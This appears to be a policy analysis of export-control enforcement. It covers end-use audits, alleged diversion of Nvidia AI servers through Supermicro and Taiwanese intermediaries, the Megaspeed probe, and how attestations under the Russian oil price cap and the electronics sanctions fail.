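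Follow-up was better for the unfavourable cases, with specialists opening investigative leads for 31 of the 38. The auditors had also planned to examine how the bureau punishes violators, but it had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the period, too few to judge. Such cases usually take four or five years.

The duty to check therefore weakened inside the agency as well as along the chain of sellers. The officer's findings had to pass through a specialist and a supervisor before they reached a list, much as information passes through the layers of Williamson's firm. These people all worked for the same government and earned nothing from the buyer, so a reseller's margin or a side payment can't explain the missing entries. The bureau attributed them to heavy workload, turnover and lack of oversight, and the auditors added the absence of written procedures. If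 information gets lost this easily without any conflict of interest, some of the losses in commercial chains probably come from ordinary neglect too.

Monitoring the specialists did make a difference, since they added 19 of the companies to the watch list only after the auditors asked whether those companies were on it. This fits Calvo and Wellisz's model, in which checks stay effective through many layers as long as somebody monitors each layer, but it suggests that supervisors weren't monitoring the specialists.

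### The bureau's answer, and an earlier audit

The bureau accepted four of the six recommendations, including written procedures, training and controls to ensure that supervisors confirm the follow-up before they close a check. It rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would make staff rush. The auditors replied that the bureau already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Their reply is reasonable, though an officer with a quota could prefer easy visits in the capital to a hard one at a remote warehouse.

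The bureau replied that the checks were effective because almost 20 per cent of those for Russia and Belarus were "non-favorable", meaning unfavourable or unverified. The audit's summary of this reply calls them all "unfavorable", which overstates the result, since officials couldn't tell what had happened in 94 of those 132 cases. The result is some evidence that specialists were choosing companies worth a visit, but it doesn't show that the visits prevented diversion, particularly when so many of the companies stayed off the lists afterwards.

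The same office had found similar problems in March 2020. Specialists used different methods to choose transactions, entered some data late or inaccurately, and left some checks open for years without a final rating. The bureau agreed to write standard procedures, but the auditors found in the 2026 audit that the resulting guides had instructions for entering data in the case system and too little detail to help anyone choose risky shipments. The checks in that audit date from 2021 to 2023, however, so current practice may be better.

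### Eleven officers

The bureau also cited a staff shortage in its defence. During the audit period it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. The Senate staff place the officers in Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Taiwan, Turkey, Singapore, Hong Kong, China and India, and the analyst in Canada. Each officer covers a surrounding area, and according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

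Officers made about 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. There were 11 officers in 2025, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), so each made almost 150 visits, about three a week. That leaves little time for a second look at a distributor's 60 customers.

Many countries have no officer responsible for them. The bureau sends "Sentinel" teams there, pairs of US-based agents who typically complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. The teams could visit each country only once every two to three years, and the programme had no budget line of its own. Checks were scarce even in some high-risk countries. Companies in Armenia were suspected of supplying Russia, and four US chip makers exported nearly 12 times as much to the country in 2023 as in 2021, yet the bureau made only five checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It made none in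 Georgia, another suspected route.

The Senate staff blamed Congress as well as the bureau. They found that funding for the bureau's core export control work had stayed flat since 2010 after inflation, while licence applications rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 40,000 in 2023. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that the bureau's funding roughly doubled from fiscal 2013 to 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The two accounts are compatible because the GAO's funding figure covers the whole bureau, including a new office for technology supply chains, and apparently isn't adjusted for inflation. The GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

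Congress has since provided 44 million dollars more, for a total of 235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* summary. Among the bureau's leaders, Peters (2026) gave the enforcement unit's funding for fiscal 2025 in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and Kessler (2026) gave the unit's funding for 2026 and the request for 2027 in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

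| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau, million dollars | 191 | 235 | 450 |
| Enforcement unit, million dollars | 87 | 122 | 301 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 officers | 25 | 65 |

The 25 probably refers to funded posts, and it isn't clear how many the bureau has filled. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported a goal of 30 officers abroad, less than half the number in the latest request. Warren's letter notes that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about a fifth of its staff, and asks how many people had left the bureau.

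Funding for 2027 is also uncertain. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would grant the full 450 million dollars, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would grant 414.2 million. Congress has not yet passed a final version. In the meantime, a temporary law keeps the bureau's funding at the 2026 level until 11 December 2026, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

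With 65 officers working at the 2025 pace, the bureau could make more than 9,500 checks a year, about five times as many as now. But the 94 unverified cases stalled after the visit, while they were with specialists and supervisors, who would then receive about five times as many reports. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the request also includes 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases. Those should help, as would software that prevents staff from closing a check until someone has updated the lists.

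### Visits by appointment

Funding doesn't guarantee access, because US officials have no general right to enter a warehouse in another country. They need the company's cooperation and the host government's consent. The bureau cited access as one reason it couldn't set a suitable number of checks in advance. A government whose ports earn money from re-exports may have little incentive to arrange a visit quickly, and it can delay one without openly refusing.

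Because an end-use check requires consent, the officer also can't surprise the company. The company may have time to tidy its records or stage a show for the inspector, as some sellers of diverted AI servers allegedly did. The engineers in Gujarat, by contrast, arrived at factories unannounced. A favourable rating after an announced visit is therefore weaker evidence than the same rating after a surprise inspection.

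If a company or its government blocks the visit, the bureau can rate the check as unverified and publish the company's name. Exporters will then hesitate to supply it, which gives the company a reason to cooperate, much as a respondent bank answers questions to keep its dollar account. But this works only if companies expect the bureau to list them, and none of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing.

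## How did restricted AI servers pass through checked sales?

Companies that sell advanced AI servers check their customers more closely than most exporters do. They ask for signed end-user statements, hold back doubtful shipments and send staff to count the machines in a customer's warehouse. US prosecutors allege that servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars still went to China without the required US licence. Most of the public evidence consists of accusations in charging documents. In the largest case, one defendant has pleaded guilty, but the others have not yet stood trial.

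### The Supermicro chain

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

In the alleged chain, Nvidia supplied the chips, Supermicro built the servers, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call "Company-1" bought them, and brokers passed them on to customers in China. According to the Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert*, Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them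 to China. Supermicro's compliance team received false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the diverted servers separately only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

The end-user statement was an attestation, and the people behind it allegedly included a director of Supermicro, the company it was meant to protect. If the charges are true, two senior people at Supermicro knew where the servers were going and kept this from the colleagues responsible for finding out. That would be worse than the usual problem, in which the seller doesn't know where its distributor sends the goods.

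*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

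Holding shipments to Company-1 put a lot of revenue at risk. According to the indictment, as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of revenue in that quarter. The indictment also alleges that the defendants pressed compliance staff to approve shipments. An employee who wanted to keep a hold in place might have had to resist a co-founder over one of the company's most profitable customers.

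### Two inspections, one set of dummies

In August 2025, Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors allege that the team counted "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China.

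The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to the Californian broadcaster KION, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 and received photos and videos from Sun instead of doing the audit.

The count established only that there were 2,107 objects that looked like servers, although a count is the kind of result that should stay reliable as it passes along a chain of intermediaries. An auditor who had picked 20 at random and asked to see them running would presumably have exposed the display.

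The US Commerce Department scheduled its own end-use check of Company-1's purchases for December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for it by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies, and that surveillance cameras recorded them doing so. EconoTimes reports that the recording was made on 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm.

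The second check was independent in that the government carried it out, but both checks relied on the same evidence, labelled machines in a warehouse, so a display set up to pass one could also pass the other.

It is less clear whether the government inspector believed the display. In a letter after the indictment, Supermicro (2026) wrote that the scheme had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team", but the company benefits if people believe nobody could have known. The Department of Justice calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection. It announced charges three months later, so the dummies can't have delayed them by much.

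### What one guilty plea establishes

Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges against Sun had three counts and didn't include obstruction. (EconoTimes gives 12 November as the date of the plea agreement, but news reports had already described the plea a month earlier.)

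Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun's guilty plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. EconoTimes adds that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

This settles Sun's guilt on those four counts but doesn't prove the indictment's allegations against Liaw. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for 2027. Chang hasn't appeared in court. There is now firm evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but the claim that a co-founder directed it from inside the company remains an allegation.

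Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself. In August 2026, the company announced the results of an investigation led by its independent directors. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, and Constantin report that the investigation cleared the current senior managers. That group no longer includes Liaw, who was a senior manager at the time of the alleged scheme.

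The same review found employees who had failed to apply export controls properly, and Supermicro dismissed some of them. According to Circuit Magazine, they worked in sales, technical support and business development, and none worked in compliance. This is consistent with the desire to sell having weakened the checks. It is harder to reconcile with the indictment's "friendly" auditor, unless that person came from outside the company or the directors saw the matter differently.

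An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, and Liaw sat on Supermicro's board. The lack of charges against Supermicro may therefore reflect a decision to accept its account that it was deceived, more than a finding that it lacked knowledge in the legal sense.

### A whitelist in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Taiwan describe stricter checks that also failed, allegedly because of insiders. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer of Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips must be on a list of customers approved by Nvidia. The buyer must also give both companies documentation of the end user and end use, and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must inspect the site.

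Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, got onto the approved list by means that prosecutors haven't disclosed. It then ordered 130 servers through Albatron Technology, one of Supermicro's distributors. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that Flying Tiger declared itself the end user and said it would install the machines in Taiwan.

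The named site belonged to a data-centre company, Chief Telecom, and had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. An inspector could notice the lack of power without knowing who was behind the buyer. But prosecutors allege that the defendants hid the shortage and that a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office told Nvidia the verification was complete. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.

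| Transaction | Servers | Allegedly delivered to Chinese buyers | Seized in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 130 | 74 | 56 |

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted eight people over the sales, including two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch. They also indicted a ninth person in a related case about false invoices. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery. One of the managers allegedly told the other about the illegal sale and agreed to share the proceeds. The alleged deal resembles the side deal in Tirole's factory example.

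The person in charge of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly received more than 21.2 million dollars from the 74 servers, or about 286,000 dollars each. If most of that was profit, the temptation was strong. In the earlier example of a reseller deciding whether to check a buyer, even the firm with 10 million dollars to lose would have skipped the check for a margin above 160,000 dollars.

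The Supermicro and Taiwanese cases count somewhat against the prediction that intermediaries with little capital cause most of the harm. Flying Tiger may fit the prediction, but the other alleged participants included employees of large, rich companies with good reason to fear a penalty. An employee keeps any share of the proceeds while the company pays the fine, so the fine deters the employee only if the company can catch them.

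### Two orders that fell through

Sellers do sometimes stop a false buyer. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, from March 2026, describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, placed in the name of a company in Thailand. The servers were worth about $170 million, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. One defendant, Tommy Shad English, allegedly signed a certificate that the servers weren't destined for China and later paid a deposit of more than $20 million.

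Before a compliance review, English asked the Californian seller to add two partners to the email thread. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip maker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand but couldn't, and the sale didn't go through. In April 2024, English allegedly tried the same seller again on behalf of a second Thai company, with another signed certificate, and failed again.

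The signed certificates didn't stop anyone from lying, but it helped that two companies asked questions and that the chip maker checked the end user itself instead of accepting the server seller's papers. The conspirators also made a mistake that more careful ones would avoid, so it isn't clear that the seller would have become suspicious without the email.

The messages in the case suggest that the defendants were looking for intermediaries as well as sellers. A draft from March 2024 contains an invitation to act as a "pass through partner for customers in China" and a promise of millions of dollars in profit per order. Evaders who can recruit new front companies don't need to find a careless existing reseller.

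*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, bases its conclusion on the Supermicro charges. The Thai orders point to a narrower conclusion. Companies seem able to catch an outsider's false story, at least a clumsy one, when nobody senior inside the company is pushing for the sale, but they do much worse when the person telling the story works for them.

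### Megaspeed, a buyer that rents out its chips

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. No government has announced charges against it, but both US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline on 16 November:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations.
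- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month, US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which continues.

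Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators had asked for its records, so nothing in the timeline suggests that its own checks detected the problem. By then, the government had been suspicious for months. An agency can't easily warn a supplier without risking that the suspect finds out, so the supplier may keep selling to a customer the government already suspects.

The agencies haven't published what they found during the visit. Even a favourable result would reveal less about a cloud operator than about an ordinary buyer. Company-1 allegedly needed dummies because the real machines had gone, but a cloud operator can keep every machine in its declared place, running and properly labelled, and still rent the capacity to a user in China. An inspector who counts the machines will find nothing wrong. The US rule of November 2026 partly addresses whether such a rental is legal.

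Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The company also says it cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls.

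A census could show whether the chips are still there, but customer records and logs would be needed to show who used them. Megaspeed also chose the law firm and presumably pays it, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The result would be more credible if a regulator repeated part of the count.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The Singaporean government says she had been the company's chief executive, chairwoman and one of its key controllers. The clearest official conclusion so far is therefore about who controlled Megaspeed rather than where its servers went. Investigations of the company and six other people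 continue.

### Who, where, whose and for whom

The cases fall into four groups, depending on which fact the seller got wrong. An identity check fails when the declared buyer is a front for someone else. A location check fails when the goods aren't where the paperwork lists them. An ownership check fails when the buyer is real but the seller doesn't know who controls it. A check on later use fails when the declared buyer keeps the goods at the declared location but lets a barred party use them.

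Several smaller cases belong to the first two groups. On 1 October 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses Lui of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). EconoTimes describes a Florida case in which the declared buyer of the chips was Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a real-estate deal. A property firm ordering AI chips should raise the same doubts as the small bakery ordering lasers in the government's guidance.

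In another case, in Los Angeles, shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. A customs officer checking the form against the rules would have had no reason to object, because the problem was where the goods went next.

The best-known failure higher up the chain came to light in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei, and the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC knew its direct customer but apparently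 not where the finished chips would end up. It found out only because TechInsights opened the final product, a check that doesn't depend on the intermediaries' paperwork.

Ownership can also be a problem inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. That isn't necessarily illegal, but a seller that checks only a customer's address will see an American company and may not ask who owns it.

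| Case | Status in early December 2026 | What failed, or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant absent | Identity and location |
| Taiwan, 130 servers | Charges | Identity and location |
| Thai orders | Charges; no servers sold | Neither: the sellers caught the false identity |
| Lui, 300 million dollars | Charges | Location, and perhaps identity |
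| Janford Realtor | US prosecution | Identity |
| Los Angeles shipments | US prosecution | Location |
| TSMC and Sophgo | Sophgo on the Entity List; it denies the link | Identity of the final customer |
| Megaspeed | Investigations, no charges announced | Ownership; possibly location and later use |
| Chinese-owned US firms | Press investigation | Ownership and later use |

Nearly all the prosecutions concern identity and location, which may reflect what can be prosecuted more than how smuggling is done. Prosecutors can show a jury a false end-user statement or a relabelled box, but hidden control is harder to prove and remote rental has often been legal. The table therefore probably understates how often checks on ownership and later use fail.

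### How much gets through?

The joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. EconoTimes lists 14 defendants in five prosecutions, presumably because it left out one case. Neither count measures how common smuggling is, since there would be six investigations whether investigators had found half of 12 smuggling rings or a tenth of 60.

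The count also lags behind events. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023 and the Thai one in May 2023, but prosecutors brought both cases in March 2026. A rise in charges in 2026 could therefore reflect more smuggling two or three years earlier, or just more investigators. The count also includes the Thai orders, which moved no servers, and leaves out the Taiwanese indictments and Megaspeed.

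Researchers have instead tried to estimate the total from indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS had to rely partly on reported cases, which are an incomplete sample, and the top of its range is more than 20 times the bottom. An estimate this imprecise can support the claim that smuggling is substantial, but it can't show whether a new rule has reduced it.

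Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that 510 million dollars' worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. If each server held eight chips and cost 400,000 dollars, the shipments contained about 10,000 chips, as many as the lower CNAS figure for all of 2024. The price is a guess and the years differ, but if the allegation is true, the lower figure looks too low, at least for 2025.

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling on this scale is plausible. In December 2025, it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. After the March indictment, it told CRN that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. It added that enforcement was "rigorous and effective".

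The lack of support should make smuggled servers less valuable and may deter some buyers. But buyers in the Taiwanese case allegedly paid enough to leave the seller with about $286,000 per machine, so they evidently thought the servers were worth buying. Sun's guilty plea also makes it hard to call at least one scheme "far-fetched".

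## What did the Russia sanctions show about attestations and promises not to re-export?

Smuggled servers leave few public records, so it is easier to judge what a chain of promises achieves by looking at the sanctions that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Price agencies report what Russian oil sells for, and customs data cover much of Russia's trade in electronics. The price cap on Russian oil requires shippers and insurers to hold attestations that the cargo was sold at or below the cap. An EU rule requires exporters of electronics and machinery to have their customers promise not to resell to Russia.

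### Insuring a cargo without knowing its price

The G7 countries, the EU and Australia introduced the price cap on Russian oil in December 2022, at 60 dollars a barrel for crude. Their companies could ship, insure or finance the oil only if the buyer had paid no more than the cap. As Liboreiro explains in *Why the EU wants to end the price cap on Russian oil* (2026), the cap was a compromise between Europe's wish to cut Russia's income and American worries about an unstable oil market. It was meant to keep the oil flowing at a lower price.

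An insurer doesn't normally know what the buyer of a cargo paid, so OFAC (2023), the US Treasury's sanctions office, sorts companies into three tiers by their access to the price.

| Tier | Examples | What they should hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1: regularly see the price | Oil traders, commodity brokers, refiners | Invoices, contracts or receipts that show the price |
| 2: can sometimes ask for it | Banks that finance trade, customs brokers, ships' agents | The same documents, or an attestation if getting them isn't practicable |
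| 3: have no direct access | Shipowners, insurers, registries that flag ships | An attestation from the customer |

An insurer can also add a policy clause excluding oil bought above the cap. Mondaq's *OFAC releases price cap determination and guidance* adds that companies in every tier should treat a customer's refusal to supply the documents as a possible sign that it paid more than the cap.

A company that collects and keeps these papers in good faith gets a "safe harbour" from strict liability. According to Mondaq (2024), the protection holds even if someone falsified the records. Like the negligence rule in Shavell's model, it rewards care, but an insurer's care consists largely of obtaining a signature, which a trader willing to lie about the price will provide.

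### One attestation per voyage

A trader can also hide part of the oil's price in the freight and insurance charges. Suppose the cap is 60 dollars and a trader sells 700,000 barrels worth 70 dollars each. Freight and insurance cost 10 dollars a barrel, so the buyer pays 80. The trader writes an invoice for 59 dollars of oil and 21 dollars of freight and insurance. The total is still 80 dollars a barrel and the oil appears to comply, but 7.7 million dollars of its price is now listed as freight and insurance. If a company linked to the seller owns the ship, the seller gets that money back as freight.

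Finkelstein, a lawyer, writes that evaders had relied on opaque costs in this way. Thompson Hine's *OFAC updates its guidance on the price caps on Russian oil* (2024) summarises two changes that OFAC made to its guidance in December 2023. Service providers now need an attestation for each loading of oil, within a set time. Companies that know the ancillary costs must also keep an itemised list of them and share it on request with others in the chain.

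The itemised list is probably the more useful change because it lets people check the invoice against outside information. Anyone who knows the tanker market can see that 21 dollars is about twice the normal cost. An attestation for each loading keeps the information current, but twelve attestations from one trader still depend on that trader's honesty. They may help a prosecutor later.

### Comparing the promises with the market

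Attestations can be checked against published oil prices, which no single trader controls. Liboreiro reports that Urals, Russia's main export grade, began to rise above 60 dollars a barrel in mid-2023. If Urals sells for 75 dollars and a cargo of 700,000 barrels has an attestation for 60, the seller has apparently given up 10.5 million dollars. That can happen under an old contract, but it shouldn't happen cargo after cargo.

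When Urals crude trades below the price cap, every attestation can be true even if nobody has checked the price, so high compliance in such a period is no evidence that the attestations are effective.

*Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* (Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2023) used customs records to study what Russia received for its crude. In the first weeks of the price cap, crude from Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports sold below the cap, while crude from its Pacific ports sold well above it. Some of the Pacific cargoes appear to have used Western ships or insurers, which suggests that some attestations were false from the start.

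Even the low price of Urals wasn't necessarily due to the cap. *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) attributes much of the discount to longer voyages to India and to India's bargaining power. Both followed from Europe's embargo on the oil, which took effect on the same day as the cap, so simply comparing prices before and after that day can't separate the effects of the two measures.

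The US imposed its first penalties under the price cap in October 2023, ten months after the cap began. The Treasury sanctioned the owners of two tankers that had used American service providers while carrying oil priced above the cap, one at more than $75 a barrel and the other at more than $80. It announced no penalty against the providers. The safe harbour is meant to protect companies that hold attestations, but this also meant they had little to fear from a false one.

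### Ships that don't need the paper

Russia's sellers could also stop using Western services. They bought old tankers with obscure owners, known as the "shadow fleet", and found insurance elsewhere. Isaac Levi of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told Liboreiro that this fleet now carries most of Russia's crude. He thinks the cap "failed to achieve its intended goals" because of weak enforcement, its design and widespread evasion.

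This departure can make the attestations look more accurate. Suppose 100 cargoes use Western insurers and half sell above the cap, so 50 attestations are false. If 45 of those 50 cargoes move to the shadow fleet, Western insurers hold 55 attestations, of which five are false. An auditor who looked only at the insurers' files would see the share of false attestations fall from 50 to 9 per cent, although Russia sells as much oil above the cap as before.

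The EU has responded by listing the ships themselves. A listed ship may not enter EU ports or receive services from EU companies. The list had 632 vessels in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), and 673 in July, according to Schuler's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto in Sweeping 21st Sanctions* (2026). A harbour official can look up a ship's identification number without knowing what anyone paid for its cargo, so this check depends much less on the people in the chain. But the EU must find each ship first, and the owners can buy more.

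The EU is also sanctioning companies that serve the shadow fleet. The April package listed a large maritime insurer, and the July package listed a crewing agency for the first time. In November 2026 the EU listed another 12 people and 101 entities (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026). The targets included shipowners, vessel managers and insurers (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026).

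### Three versions of the cap

By late 2026 the members of the price cap coalition no longer applied the same rule.

| Authority | Cap on crude, dollars a barrel | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 44.10 | Frozen in July; a full ban on maritime services is possible later |
| UK | Cut from 60 to 47.60 in September 2025 | Still amending the licences attached to the cap in October |
| US | 60 | Paused for some cargoes from March; Russian diesel authorised in October |

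The EU's cap adjusted automatically to market prices, so the disruption caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could have raised it sharply. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*, ambassadors hurried to fix it at about 44 dollars a barrel before the deadline. Schuler reports that the freeze lasts until 15 July 2027, with a review before then. A low cap reduces honest sellers' earnings, but it also makes it more profitable to lie on attestations or leave the price-cap system. If Urals sold for 80 dollars a barrel, a false attestation on 700,000 barrels would be worth about 25 million dollars.

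Under a complete ban on maritime services, an EU insurer would have to refuse all Russian crude, so the price would no longer matter. Liboreiro writes that Sweden and Finland favoured a ban partly because it would curb falsified documents and make things easier for EU companies. The Commission proposed the ban in February 2026, but the April package contains only the legal basis for it. The ban depends on agreement within the G7 and the price cap coalition, according to *20th sanctions package* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW.

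The British figure in the table comes from OFSI's *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance* (2025). On 1 October 2026, OFSI extended exemptions for Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's Far East, until the end of the year, according to the specialist blog post *October 1, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026).

The United States has moved the other way, issuing a licence in March 2026 for Russian oil already aboard ships. The licence also paused the US price cap, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Temporary US sanctions relief for Russian seaborne oil products*. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC issues General License No. 134C* (2026) reports a further extension on 18 May for cargoes loaded by 17 April. The Baltic Exchange warned shippers in *US issues General License 134 (GL 134) on Russian oil cargoes* (2026) that the EU and UK caps had not changed. An American company could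 therefore serve a cargo that its European partner had to refuse.

*October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) reports that in October the US government authorised trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States. A week later President Trump waived most of a new sanctions law just before it took effect. China Daily's *Trump waives some Russia-related sanctions, tariffs* (2026) lists restrictions on the shadow fleet among the waived measures. Fuel prices were high and an election was near, so the government that had designed much of the system had reasons to want more Russian fuel on the market. The quality of attestations had little to do with these decisions.

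### Chips and machine tools

Electronics are a different problem because the sanctioning countries want none to reach Russia. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a Common High Priority List of 50 customs codes for the goods Russia most needs for weapons, including processors, memory chips, radio parts and computer-controlled machine tools. But the codes are broad, and the same one can cover a chip for a missile and a chip for a washing machine.

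The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia imported about 8.8 billion dollars' worth of these goods from January to October 2023, only a tenth less than before the invasion. Companies based in the sanctioning countries had made a little over 40 per cent of them. Most of the goods reached Russia through other countries, above all China and Hong Kong, with Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as smaller routes.

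The figure for Western firms is based on where each company has its headquarters. A US chip maker may produce a part in Malaysia and sell it to a distributor in Taiwan, so the part may never have been in the US even if its sale to Russia broke US rules. Customs records also miss goods that smugglers hide or describe falsely, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, at least for the number of chips.

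Whether routes move after a crackdown is harder to establish. In April 2026 the EU tightened export restrictions on 28 entities outside Russia, in China (including Hong Kong), Turkey, the UAE and Thailand. The next such list, in July, also named companies in India, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Evaders may have moved to countries with weaker controls, or investigators may have just begun looking at new countries. A better test would be to track one product month by month and check whether sales through a second country rise by as much as sales through the first one fall.

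### What four chip makers could see

In September 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments why their chips kept appearing in Russian weapons. It requested information about their compliance procedures, how they handled reports about such weapons, and their exports since 2021 to Russia and ten other countries. In September 2024 the subcommittee's majority staff concluded that the companies' efforts were "abjectly lacking", and representatives of all four testified the same day.

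The companies had more to go on than their distributors' assurances. Researchers who took apart captured weapons had published the makers' names, and the four companies' own sales data showed a twelvefold rise in exports to Armenia. A chip in a missile doesn't prove much about its maker, because it may have left the factory before the invasion or passed through five resellers after an ordinary sale. A manufacturer can't realistically follow every cheap component, but it could notice the rise in exports without persuading any distributor to name a customer.

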